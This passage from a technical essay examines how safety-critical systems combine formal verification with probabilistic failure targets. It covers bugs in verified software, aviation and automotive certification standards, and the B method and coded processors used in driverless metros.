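Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo later found a way to do without C. If an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is, then the assessor can be at least 85% confident that both are, and so that the system's probability of failure is below 10⁻⁸. This rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", doesn't limit how high the probability of failure could be within the remaining 15% of doubt.

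The two-channel argument also applies to aircraft in which B monitors A and raises an alarm, but there a false alarm can be dangerous too. In 1997 an Airbus A300 flying as American Airlines Flight 903 stalled several times and rolled violently. A monitor was designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees a second as physically implausible, and so as evidence of a faulty data connection. It triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as specified. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that there is little point in demanding a near-perfect monitor if the signal it checks is a poor sign of danger.

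### Bugs in verified software

The record of verified software gives some indication of whether 10⁻², let alone 10⁻⁴, is a believable value for pB. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep several servers' data consistent. They found 16 bugs, but none in the verified protocols that coordinate the servers, even after more than eight months of searching. Such protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and a one-year sample of bug reports from four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total bug counts, since the unverified systems have far more features and users.

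Eleven of the 16 bugs involved the thin layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk. Verdi treated each network read as a whole client request, and crashed when a read returned only part of one. It also erased its old snapshot of the data before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data. Another Verdi crash happened in code that Coq had generated from the verified program. When a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the lead server ran out of stack memory, which the proof didn't cover.

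Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program so that it no longer filtered out duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness didn't include exactly-once execution. The last three bugs were in verification tools. One of them made IronFleet's tools report any program as correct if the prover crashed.

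These categories match Rushby's hazards quite well, but in a different order. Rushby expected wrong specifications to matter most, whereas most of the bugs here came from gaps around the proof. Tools come second, although their faults were in supporting code and not in the parts that do the reasoning. Sixteen bugs in three prototypes are too few to settle the ranking, and specification errors may simply be harder to find.

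Compilers show a similar pattern. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its assembly output behaves as the source program does, provided that the source program has well-defined behaviour. Fonseca and colleagues report that an earlier team tested 11 compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. Csmith found wrong-code bugs in unproved parts of CompCert, but none in its middle stages, where every other compiler had some. The team's paper, quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), reports that by early 2011 Csmith could no longer make the development version of CompCert produce wrong code, after about six years of processor time.

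CompCert's proof relies on Coq, in which people have found about one critical bug a year on average, according to a figure cited by Monniaux and Boulmé. They think such a bug is highly unlikely to do harm, even though the rate seems high beside Rushby's 10⁻⁵ for faulty tools. The bug would have to let a wrong optimisation through by accident, go unnoticed by anyone reading the code, and take effect too rarely for tests to reveal it. As Fonseca and colleagues point out, a verified component can violate a verified property only if the program has a bug and the verification has a matching bug that hides it.

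Proofs leave gaps even for the simple monitors that might serve as channel B. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes CopilotVerifier, a tool that checks automatically generated monitors. The tool analyses the intermediate form that the compiler Clang produces from the program, so its guarantee depends on Clang and on a model of that intermediate form. Compiling the same monitor with different settings could in principle change what it does.

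Verdi, Chapar and CompCert all contained faults that could produce wrong results. For a complete program of that size, it is safest to assume that pB is close to 1, even if the central part has a proof. A value such as 10⁻² is plausible only for a much smaller component whose interfaces engineers can test thoroughly, and none of these bug hunts covered a component like that.

### What failure-free testing can add

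Zhao and colleagues explain why a long run of successful tests may do little to show that B is probably perfect. A perfect program would pass every test, but a program that fails once in a trillion demands would almost certainly pass them all too. Unless the assessor can rule out such programs in advance, testing can't distinguish them from perfect ones.

Zhao and colleagues therefore define a "quasi-perfect" channel as one whose probability of failure on demand is at most some tiny number ε. For a reactor that expects 100 demands in its lifetime, an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives a 99% chance of no failures. If pB now stands for the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

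P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

The first term allows for failures of a quasi-perfect B. Setting ε to zero gives the original theorem.

In one example, ε is 10⁻⁶. The assessor believes that at least 90% of the programs the development process produces are perfect, and that at most 7.4% fail more than about once in 700 demands. The table shows upper limits on the remaining doubt about B after it passes every test.

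| Tests without failure | Chance that B is not perfect | Chance that B is not quasi-perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| 10,000,000 | 2.8% | 0.00013% |

In the worst case that fits these beliefs, the doubtful programs fail just over once in a million demands. About 90% of them would pass 100,000 tests, but only 1 in 22,000 would pass ten million. Quasi-perfection therefore helps only after more tests than most projects can realistically run.

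A worst-case bound based on a few stated beliefs can also be too high to be useful. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that pB is below 10⁻². The bound on the system's average probability of failure is then about 0.05, because the system could be certain to fail in the other 5% of cases. If the assessor is also certain that pA is no worse than 10⁻³ and pB no worse than 10⁻¹, the bound drops to 5.2 × 10⁻⁶, nearly 10,000 times lower. Almost all the improvement comes from claims of certainty about extreme cases, which are hard to support with evidence.

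A cautious assumption may also stop being cautious when new data arrive. Recall the assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. If A fails on some demand and B handles it correctly, this assumption implies that B is certainly perfect and the system will never fail, although one success is not enough to prove that. *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system* (Popov, 2021) shows that the assumption stays conservative as long as neither channel fails, but that predictions may become too optimistic after a failure.

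### Can anyone measure pB?

Littlewood and Rushby acknowledged in 2012 that nobody had any experience of assessing probabilities of imperfection. A reviewer of Zhao and colleagues' paper asked why assessors, who might face legal consequences for a mistake, would be more willing to guess a few points of a probability distribution than all of it. Zhao and colleagues' reply is a reasonable defence of their method, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the probability of imperfection. They replied that the method makes the assessor's task much simpler, and that a nervous assessor can choose more pessimistic values. An assessor who can't defend even those should decline to give any, and then can't use the method to make a trustworthy claim about the system.

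*Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes supporting a claim of perfection with the record of similar systems that came from the same development process and have run for a long time without failing. If a process has produced n systems and all of them were perfect, the confidence that it makes imperfect ones less than 1% of the time is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This reaches 95% after about 300 systems. For a limit of 0.01%, it takes about 30,000. Even then, a system that hasn't failed yet may not be perfect, and engineers may disagree about which earlier systems are similar enough to count. A very good record could perhaps justify the 10⁻² in the Sizewell example, but Rushby's 10⁻⁴ would still depend mostly on expert judgement of the specification, the proof and the tests.

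## How do aviation and automotive rules combine hardware failure targets with verified software?

Aviation and automotive regulators set numerical limits for random hardware faults. For software and complex chip designs, they prescribe how thoroughly developers must specify, check and test their work. The safety assessment of the whole system uses both kinds of evidence, but only the hardware evidence is numerical. Regulators approve aircraft and cars without a measured probability of imperfection.

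### Where 10⁻⁹ comes from

The best-known limit is aviation's 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains it with an imaginary fleet. One hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, fly about 10⁷ hours between them. Each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, which makes 100 in all. If each condition has a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number of catastrophes over the life of the fleet is

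10⁷ hours × 100 conditions × 10⁻⁹ per hour = 1

Each condition has about a 1% chance of ever occurring, so it is reasonable not to expect any particular one. The chance that at least one of the 100 occurs is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them. They concluded that all system failures together should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10⁷ hours. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft was impractical, so they assumed at most 100 catastrophic conditions and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹.

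Rushby points out that recent aircraft types have production runs in the thousands. If 5,000 aircraft flew the schedule above, a condition that just met the 10⁻⁹ limit would have a 39% chance of occurring at some point. That is hard to reconcile with the legal wording. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) requires every catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which it defines, without a number, as "not anticipated to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes" of the type.

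The FAA's active guidance on the rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines "extremely improbable" as an average probability per flight hour "on the order of" 10⁻⁹ or less, though a result up to three times higher may still pass. The FAA treats the figure as a guideline. Meeting it is some evidence of compliance but may not be enough, and it doesn't establish compliance if experience shows that the failure can happen.

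The rule also forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe. Designers have to assume that any one part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is. If losing one computer would bring down the aircraft, the design breaks the rule even if that computer runs perfectly verified software.

### Numbers for hardware, levels for software

For random faults, engineers typically draw a fault tree, following methods in the industry guideline ARP4761 (now at revision A). They start with a catastrophic condition and work down to the part failures that could cause it. An OR gate joins failures that are each sufficient on their own, and engineers add their probabilities, as in the union bound. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen, and engineers multiply their probabilities after separately analyzing whether the failures are independent.

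Suppose a monitor fails unnoticed at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and mechanics check it every 100 hours. Just before a check, the chance that it has already failed is about 1 in 1,000. If the equipment it watches fails at 10⁻⁶ per hour, an AND gate gives a combined rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The 2024 rule limits the probability of hidden failures to 1 in 1,000 when only one more failure would cause a catastrophe. It also limits the remaining risk after a hidden failure to about 10⁻⁵ per hour. A design can't use both limits in full, because their product, 10⁻⁸ per hour, is too high for a catastrophic failure.

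Software follows a different process, set out in DO-178C, the industry guideline for airborne software. The guideline assigns each program a level from A to E according to the worst failure it could contribute to. Each level has a list of objectives, such as reviewing the requirements or tracing each requirement to code and tests. The table shows how the levels correspond to the FAA's limits. The objective counts come from Rushby and apply to the previous edition, DO-178B.

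| Worst effect of failure | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 66 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 65 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 57 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 28 |
| None | No limit | E | 0 |

Under DO-178B, a Level A rating doesn't mean that software fails less than once in a billion hours. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) quotes the standard's statement that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software", and that safety assessors therefore can't use software levels as they use hardware failure rates. DO-178C has sections on software reliability models and service history, but the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists them under "Alternative Methods", outside the normal route.

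A complex chip needs both kinds of evidence. The rate at which it fails from wear goes into the fault tree. The guideline DO-254 addresses possible design errors in its logic through assurance levels and required activities, much as DO-178C does for software. Commercial processors fit this scheme poorly because the aircraft maker didn't design them. *AMC 20-152A* (2020), guidance on complex chips from the European regulator EASA, covers levels A to C and leaves the effects of particle strikes to a separate review.

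People in the industry disagree about how the two kinds of evidence relate. When EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, consulted on a proposal in 2016, Airbus objected that assigning an assurance level is not a safety objective. EASA partly accepted the comment and replied that for development errors, an objective such as "extremely improbable" becomes a required level of confidence in the development process, for example Level A. In effect, EASA regards Level A as the counterpart of 10⁻⁹ for development errors, although no calculation connects them.

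### What credit a proof earns

DO-333, the December 2011 formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use formal analysis to meet verification objectives that they would otherwise meet with reviews or tests. For example, a proof that the code satisfies its detailed requirements can replace many unit tests. Developers must show that their method is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as true, and must state and justify every assumption behind the analysis.

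Replacing tests with proofs can remove checks for incomplete requirements and extra code. Level A requires a test criterion called Modified Condition/Decision Coverage (MC/DC), under which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program acts only when A and B are both true, this takes three tests: both true, only A true, and only B true. Rushby points out that engineers derive these tests from the requirements, so the requirements have to be about as detailed as the code, and running the tests reveals any code that no test reaches. A proof that the code meets its requirements does not automatically provide these checks. DO-333 therefore calls for separate evidence that the requirements are complete and that the code contains nothing extra.

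Some testing on the real computer is also still required, because a proof about code doesn't show that the code works with its hardware. A proof counts only toward meeting objectives. It doesn't reduce any failure rate in the fault tree, because the tree has no failure rate for software.

DO-178C also assumes that the requirements are safe. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the guideline's implicit argument and found that it depends fundamentally on a separate system safety process.

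### Cars and general industry

The automotive standard ISO 26262 divides the work similarly. Engineers write safety goals for a vehicle, such as "the steering never turns the wheels without a command". They assign each goal an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest, based on how severe the harm could be, how often drivers are in a situation where it could happen, and how easily a driver could prevent it.

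Hardware for a safety goal has to meet three numerical targets. The first is an hourly rate at which random faults violate the goal. The second, the single-point fault metric, is the share of the hardware's total failure rate that remains after subtracting faults that can violate the goal on their own and that no safety mechanism catches. The third, the latent fault metric, is the share of that remaining rate that doesn't come from latent faults, which stay hidden and are harmless until a second fault occurs, such as a dead alarm.

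| | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly target | Below 100 FIT | Below 100 FIT | Below 10 FIT |
| Single-point fault metric | At least 90% | At least 97% | At least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | At least 60% | At least 80% | At least 90% |

The ASIL B figures are recommendations. ASIL A has no required values, although Busch's *Automated Safety Verification for Automotive Microcontrollers* gives a range of targets up to 1,000 FIT.

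The percentages depend on diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous faults that the safety mechanisms detect or control. Engineers usually estimate it by simulating a chip with one fault at a time and checking whether an alarm goes off. Each simulation follows only one set of inputs, so a fault that is harmless in one run may cause harm in another. Formal tools can consider all inputs. Busch, of the chipmaker Infineon, writes that these tools can prove 100% coverage for simple parts that a safety mechanism fully protects.

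Proof can also shorten the simulations. *Use of Formal Methods for verification and optimization of Fault Lists*, by da Silva, Bagbaba and colleagues, reports that formal methods reduced the number of faults to simulate by an average of 29.5% across 16 benchmark circuits, with reductions ranging from under 1% to over 70%. Most of the reduction came from grouping faults so that simulating one predicts the behaviour of the rest, and a smaller part came from proving that some faults could never affect the monitored signals.

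ISO 26262 handles systematic faults, including all software faults, through development and verification activities that become stricter from ASIL A to D. It recommends formal verification of software units at ASIL C and D but does not assign a failure rate to the result.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), which railways also use. Habli and colleagues list two sets of limits, one for functions in continuous or frequent use and one for functions that rarely have to act.

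| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

The ASIL D target of 10 FIT, or 10⁻⁸ per hour, lies on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4, while aviation's 10⁻⁹ is at the strict end of SIL 4. These comparisons are only approximate, because the aviation limit applies to a failure condition of an aircraft, the ASIL D target to a safety goal of a car, and a SIL to a single safety function. The number of failures also depends on fleet size. If ten million cars each drive 400 hours a year and just meet the ASIL D target, together they will violate the safety goal about 40 times a year.

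### A worked fault tree

In an example with invented figures, an electric steering controller has an ASIL D goal of never turning the wheels without a command. Faults that could cause an unwanted turn occur in its main processor at a rate of 500 FIT. Diagnostic circuits detect 99% of these faults and alert a second, much simpler processor, which opens a switch that cuts power to the steering motor. The driver can then steer by hand. The second processor and the switch together fail at 100 FIT, and their failures go unnoticed until they are needed. The car runs for 10,000 hours in its lifetime.

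Engineers have proved that, on working hardware, the main program never commands an unwanted turn and the second program always opens the switch when it receives an alert.

The chance that the switch or second processor has already failed when an alert arrives averages λT/2, which is 10⁻⁷ × 10,000 / 2, or 0.0005. An OR gate at the top of the tree joins four branches:

| Cause of an unwanted turn | Calculation | Rate |
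|---|---|---|
| Main processor fault that the diagnostics miss | 500 × 0.01 | 5 FIT |
| Detected fault, but the switch or second processor has already failed | 495 × 0.0005 | 0.25 FIT |
| Wrong software on working hardware | Proofs and required activities | No figure |
| Design error in a processor | Required activities | No figure |
| Total | | 5.25 FIT |

The total meets the 10 FIT target. The theorem about the main program supports leaving the software branch without a figure. The theorem about the second program supports the 0.25 FIT figure, which assumes that a detected fault is harmless whenever the switch and second processor work. The second program's separate hardware matters because its theorem would not apply on the faulty main processor.

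Neither theorem supports the 99% coverage figure. If the real coverage is 98%, the total rises to 10.2 FIT and the design misses its target. At the 1,000 FIT that Rushby gives for hardware in general, even 99% coverage would leave 10 FIT of undetected faults, which is already too many.

The design also fails the latent fault metric. The hardware has a combined failure rate of 600 FIT, of which 5 FIT count against the single-point metric, so it passes that metric at 99.2%. Of the other 595 FIT, the 100 FIT in the switch and second processor stay hidden, so the latent metric is 1 − 100/595, or 83%, which is below the required 90%. A test at every start that finds 90% of those hidden faults would raise the latent metric to 98%. The problem was not visible in the hourly rate because the hidden faults added only a quarter of a FIT to it.

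We can also assign the software branch a probability of imperfection. Over the car's life of 10,000 hours, 5.25 FIT gives a 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ chance of an unwanted turn from random faults. Suppose an assessor puts the chance of a critical fault in the software at 10⁻⁴, the total that Rushby suggested for a small verified component. By the union bound, the overall chance of an unwanted turn is then at most about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, with about two thirds of it from the software.

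Random faults and doubt about the software also have different consequences for a fleet. Among a million such cars, random faults would cause about 52 unwanted turns, spread over many years. The doubt about the software is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all million cars share a flaw.

On the System Safety Mailing List (2024), the software engineering researcher Derek Jones objected that a software failure rate of zero becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy, since software can then never be the cause of a failure. Accident investigators can still find software at fault, but the objection does apply to the calculation. A branch without a figure adds nothing to the total, so 5.25 FIT describes the whole controller only if its software and processor designs have no dangerous errors.

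### Do more activities produce fewer failures?

Critics argue that nothing connects the activities these standards require to the failure rates paired with them. Rushby finds the step from Level B to Level A especially puzzling because the tolerable failure rate drops a hundredfold, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, yet the only additional objective is MC/DC testing. Tests can measure reliability only if each input is as likely as it would be in service. Engineers choose MC/DC tests to exercise the logic of the code, so passing them gives no estimate of a failure rate.

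Habli and colleagues describe a large gap between following a good process and achieving a required failure rate. They cite the safety engineer Felix Redmill, who wrote that the processes IEC 61508 assigns to each safety integrity level reflect value judgements, and that following them carefully doesn't necessarily achieve the level. John McDermid, a software safety researcher at York, looked for evidence that higher levels produce software with lower failure rates and did not find it. He called the assumption questionable, though he cautioned that his assessment was not conclusive. Habli and colleagues propose that developers write an explicit argument for each safety function, showing why the evidence about that particular software is strong enough. This would make the gap easier to examine, but it wouldn't produce a failure rate.

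The main defence is the service record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error, and that software had prevented many accidents. Improved ground-proximity warnings, which depend on software, had largely eliminated crashes in which disoriented pilots flew working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes had once caused half of all aviation deaths. The FAA similarly defends keeping the Concorde values on the grounds that the safety achieved in service, using both fail-safe design and calculation, remains acceptable.

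Service experience can provide more statistical support than any test before approval. To be 95% confident that the rate of software-caused catastrophes is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the limit for all system failures together, a fleet needs about 30 million flight hours without one. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would reach that total in ten years. But this evidence arrives after approval and applies to designs already flying. It also can't show which activities kept the failure rate low. Rushby suggests several causes outside the guidelines, including thorough accident investigations, slow change between aircraft generations, and a small number of experienced suppliers with a strong safety culture. A newcomer who met every objective in DO-178C would not automatically have those advantages.

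The record has since worsened. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. Because the software did what its requirements specified, the accidents are weak evidence about whether DO-178C produces correct code, but they do count against the wider process that is supposed to supply safe requirements.

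The probability of imperfection partly answers the critics. In Rushby's imaginary fleet, a condition with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour has a 1% chance of occurring during the fleet's life. An assessor who is 99% sure that the software is perfect can make the same claim about the fleet's lifetime, and being 99% sure is a far more believable goal than measuring a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. But the claim doesn't limit how many catastrophes imperfect software causes. More than one aircraft may crash before regulators ground the fleet, as happened with the 737 MAX.

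## How do driverless metros join formal proof to a calculated hardware error probability?

In the steering example, the proofs held only on working hardware, so engineers had to estimate how often the hardware fails and how many failures the diagnostics miss. Engineers avoid most of that estimating in driverless metros because the computers check continually that they are executing the proved program correctly, and the train stops if a check fails. The main number engineers need is the chance that the check misses an error, which they can calculate from the size of a code.

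Dolle (2007), an engineer at the train-control maker Siemens, describes the two techniques that driverless metros combine. The B method protects a program's source code against design mistakes, and the Vital Coded Processor checks that the machine executes the source code correctly.

### From specification to code in proved steps

The B method, invented by Jean-Raymond Abrial, uses one mathematical language for both the specification and the program. Engineers start with an abstract model of what the software must do. They then refine it step by step, replacing abstract notions, such as sets, with integers and comparisons that a computer can handle. At each step, a tool lists all the statements engineers must prove to show that the new version keeps the properties of the old one.

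Dolle's example is a rule that a train inside a forbidden zone must apply its emergency brake. The abstract model treats the train and the zone as sets of positions along the track, and the brake is on exactly when the sets overlap. In the refined version, the train covers positions a to b, the zone covers c to d, and the program compares these numbers in a chain of seven cases. The proof needs eight lemmas, one for each case and one for the possibility that no case applies.

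One of the lemmas is false as printed. Its second case, whose proof Dolle leaves as an exercise, keeps the brake off when b ≤ c. If the train covers positions 3 to 5 and the zone covers 5 to 9, both include position 5, so the brake should be on. The test should be b < c. Testers would notice this error only if they tried a train that had just touched the edge of the zone, but anyone attempting the proof would get stuck on this case.

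Atelier B, the main tool for the method, proves 80 to 90% of the lemmas automatically, and engineers guide it through the rest. *Scalability of Formal Methods* (Mentre, 2014) reports that a 2006 project proved all of its lemmas. Siemens does no unit testing on this software, because the proofs already check what unit tests would.

### A code that survives arithmetic

A simple arithmetic code multiplies every number by a constant A. The sum of two multiples of A is also a multiple of A, so the computer can add coded numbers directly. A corrupted result will probably not be a multiple of A, so a divisibility check can detect it. But if the processor subtracts instead of adding, or fetches the wrong variable, the result is still a multiple of A and the check misses the error.

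Schiffel (2011), in *Hardware Error Detection Using AN-Codes*, explains how the Vital Coded Processor closes this gap. Each variable gets its own signature B, and a number D changes on every cycle of the program, so that

coded x = A × x + B + D

Suppose a program computes z = x + y, with A = 97 and D = 4. If x is 12 with signature 20, its coded form is 1,164 + 20 + 4 = 1,188. If y is 5 with signature 33, its coded form is 485 + 33 + 4 = 522. The program adds them and subtracts the extra D, which gives 1,706. Dividing by 97 gives 17, the correct sum, with a remainder of 57.

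That remainder is 20 + 33 + 4, whatever the values of x and y. A tool can therefore work out from the source code, before the program runs, that z must have signature 53. The table shows what happens to the remainder when an error occurs.

| Error | Coded result | Remainder (should be 57) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,706 | 57 |
| One bit of the result flips, adding 64 | 1,770 | 24 |
| The processor subtracts instead of adding | 662 | 80 |
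| It fetches another variable (value 8, signature 71) | 2,035 | 95 |
| It uses y from the previous cycle (value 6, D = 3) | 1,802 | 56 |

Only an error that changes the result by an exact multiple of 97 gets through.

Siemens stores the plain value X_F beside a separate check number X_C:

X_C = −(2ᵏ × X_F mod A) + B + D

Adding 2ᵏ × X_F to X_C gives a multiple of A plus B + D, so the same remainder test works. At the end of each cycle, a separate circuit compares the signatures with the predicted ones. If they differ, it switches every output to its restrictive setting. The clock that supplies D and this circuit must both be trustworthy, so Siemens builds the circuit to be inherently fail-safe.

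### The chance of missing an error

Suppose a coded word has w bits for the value and n extra bits for checking. Of the 2ʷ⁺ⁿ possible words, only 2ʷ are valid. If an error is equally likely to turn a valid word into any other word, the chance that it produces another valid one is

(2ʷ − 1) / (2ʷ⁺ⁿ − 1) ≈ 2⁻ⁿ

With eight data bits and eight check bits, 255 of the 65,535 possible errors go undetected, or 1 in 257. Siemens uses a code constant A of about 10¹⁴, equivalent to roughly 47 check bits, so the chance of missing an error is about 10⁻¹⁴.

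This probability is per error, so multiplying it by the error rate gives the rate of undetected errors. At Rushby's figure of 10⁻⁶ hardware failures per hour, the result is 10⁻²⁰ per hour. Dolle gives a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour for the whole train-control system on New York's Canarsie Line. The processors could make 100,000 errors an hour before the rate of undetected errors reached 10⁻⁹ per hour, so Dolle can write that the level of safety depends on the size of the code and not on the reliability of the hardware.

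The calculation assumes that errors scatter evenly over all possible words, but a particle strike usually flips just one bit or a few, and some values of A are much better than others at catching such small changes. Hoffmann, Ulbrich and colleagues, in *A Practitioner's Guide to Software-based Soft-Error Mitigation Using AN-Codes*, injected every possible two-bit error into the registers of a small coded program. The code missed none with A = 58,659, but with A = 58,368 it missed 77 of the 21,596 errors that only it could have caught. That is 1 in 280, compared with a theoretical rate of about 1 in 58,000.

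A discrepancy of that size would do little harm on a metro, because even if the railway code were a thousand times worse than the theory, undetected errors would occur at 10⁻¹⁷ per hour. Errors that produce a valid code word for a systematic reason are more worrying, because a larger A may not help. Hoffmann and colleagues also found these in three experiments, where a corrupted program counter made the program jump ahead to its exit and pick up correctly coded values that the compiler had left in registers. They found the problem only because they had tried every single-bit fault, and they fixed it by clearing the registers first. Schiffel found no published measurements of how many errors the Vital Coded Processor detects, so the public case for 10⁻¹⁴ is theoretical, although two outside bodies have certified the Siemens product.

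### Why nobody has to prove the compiler correct

If a compiler turns an addition into a subtraction, the signature at run time will differ from the one predicted from the source code, just as if the processor had made the mistake. Ouédraogo, Ilik and Straßburger describe in *Formally verified source code optimization for safety critical software* how Siemens extends this check back to the B program. Two separately written translators turn the B program into Ada, a conventional programming language. One translation goes to the compiler and the other to the tool that predicts the signatures. A mistake in either translator, the compiler or the linker should therefore produce a mismatch, and the paper applies the same 2⁻ⁿ bound to mistakes in all four.

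For these tools, the bound also assumes that the compiler and the signature tool don't misread the same Ada instruction in the same way. If they did, the predicted and actual signatures would agree, however many bits they have. Dolle rules this out because the compiler is a commercial product and Siemens wrote the signature tool separately. That is a reasonable argument, but it doesn't provide a probability.

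The complete argument has four links, and only the last has a calculated number.

| Link | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Written requirements to abstract model | Review and functional tests |
| Abstract model to detailed B program | Proof |
| B program to Ada | Two independent translators |
| Ada to what the machine does | Coded processor, with a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of missing an error |

The coding also slows the program down. Each operation becomes a call to a special library, so an ordinary compiler can't simplify the code. Ouédraogo and colleagues wrote an optimiser for it and proved in Coq that it preserves the program's behaviour. The proof matters because an optimiser that processed both translations could introduce the same mistake into the program and the predicted signatures.

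### From the RER to New York

A consortium developed the coded processor in the 1980s for SACEM, a system that helps drivers on line A of the RER, the Paris regional railway. A coded processor will correctly execute a badly designed program, so the Paris transport operator RATP also wanted stronger evidence about the design. Its analysts rewrote the specification mathematically and proved, partly by hand, that the finished code matched it. They found about 20 design errors, but the work was very expensive because it was done after the software had been written.

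RATP required formal methods from the start of its next project, the driverless Line 14. Line 14 was the first industrial use of B. Siemens later used B and the coded processor together on other lines, including the Canarsie Line in 2006. CLEARSY's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* gives figures for the Roissy airport shuttle, which opened in 2007. CLEARSY, the French company that sells Atelier B, wrote the shuttle's safety software for Siemens.

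| Software | Lines of B | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Canarsie Line | About 270,000 | Over 80,000 |
| Roissy, track section controllers | 256,653 | 62,056 |
| Roissy, alarm control unit | 65,722 | 12,811 |

That is roughly one proof for every three to five lines, counting comments. An automatic tool derived 75% of the detailed Canarsie model from the abstract one, which engineers had done by hand for Line 14.

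Dolle reported in 2007 that nobody had found an anomaly in software developed this way since Line 14 opened. This is a supplier's account of its own product, but it fits the earlier evidence that bugs in verified systems cluster outside the proved parts. It can't confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If 100 computers had run without a failure for nine years, they would have logged about 8 million hours, which would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Ouédraogo and colleagues give a higher figure for Siemens systems, a random failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is the upper limit for the strictest railway integrity level.

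### Two processors instead of a code

CLEARSY's own product drops the arithmetic code and compares several copies of the program. *The CLEARSY safety platform* (Lecomte, Déharbe and Oliveira, 2020) describes a board with two ordinary microcontrollers. Engineers write and prove one B program, then turn it into machine code in two ways. CLEARSY's own compiler produces one version, and the other is translated into C and compiled with GCC. Each microcontroller runs both versions, so four copies are running at any time.

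Each microcontroller compares the variables of its two versions on every cycle, and the two microcontrollers compare their variables with each other at least every 50 milliseconds. After any mismatch, the board cuts power to its outputs and does nothing until someone resets it. An output works only if both microcontrollers work, because one supplies its power and the other sends its command.

Lecomte and colleagues take the failure rate of each microcontroller as 10⁻⁵ per hour. If failures are independent, both will fail within 50 milliseconds of each other at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per hour, and this is dangerous only if they also produce the same wrong answer. Independent failures are therefore negligible. But if one failure in a thousand made both microcontrollers wrong in the same way, the dangerous failure rate would be 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is the limit for the strictest level.

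None of the tools has been proved correct. Once the safety analysis has ruled out shared causes, Lecomte and colleagues consider the chance of both chains having the same bug at the same time "lower than the probability of disappearance of the atmosphere" and neglect it, as railway standards allow. The coded processor also depends on two tools being independent, but it needs only one main processor and has a calculated detection probability for random errors. The CLEARSY board is cheaper and easier to understand, but its safety case depends more heavily on the copies not failing in the same way. By 2020 assessors had certified it three times. *Low Cost High Integrity Platform* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) lists earlier uses of the board's building blocks in platform door controllers in São Paulo and Stockholm.

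### What the trains make possible

Both designs turn a dangerous error into a stop, so they need a safe state that is always available. Stops also interrupt service. At 10⁻⁵ failures per hour for each microcontroller, a CLEARSY board would shut down about once in 50,000 hours, and a network with 100 boards would have a shutdown about every three weeks. A railway can accept these shutdowns or add a third processor and use majority voting.

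The programs also have to be simple. The signature tool requires a program's data flow to be known in advance, and the signatures must come out the same whichever branch the program takes. According to Schiffel, this rules out allocating memory at run time. The Canarsie software has 270,000 lines of B, but its structure is fixed. CLEARSY's board is for much simpler programs than a metro's automatic pilot, so the proofs are almost fully automatic. The board's version of B allows only one condition in each test and replaces arithmetic that could overflow.

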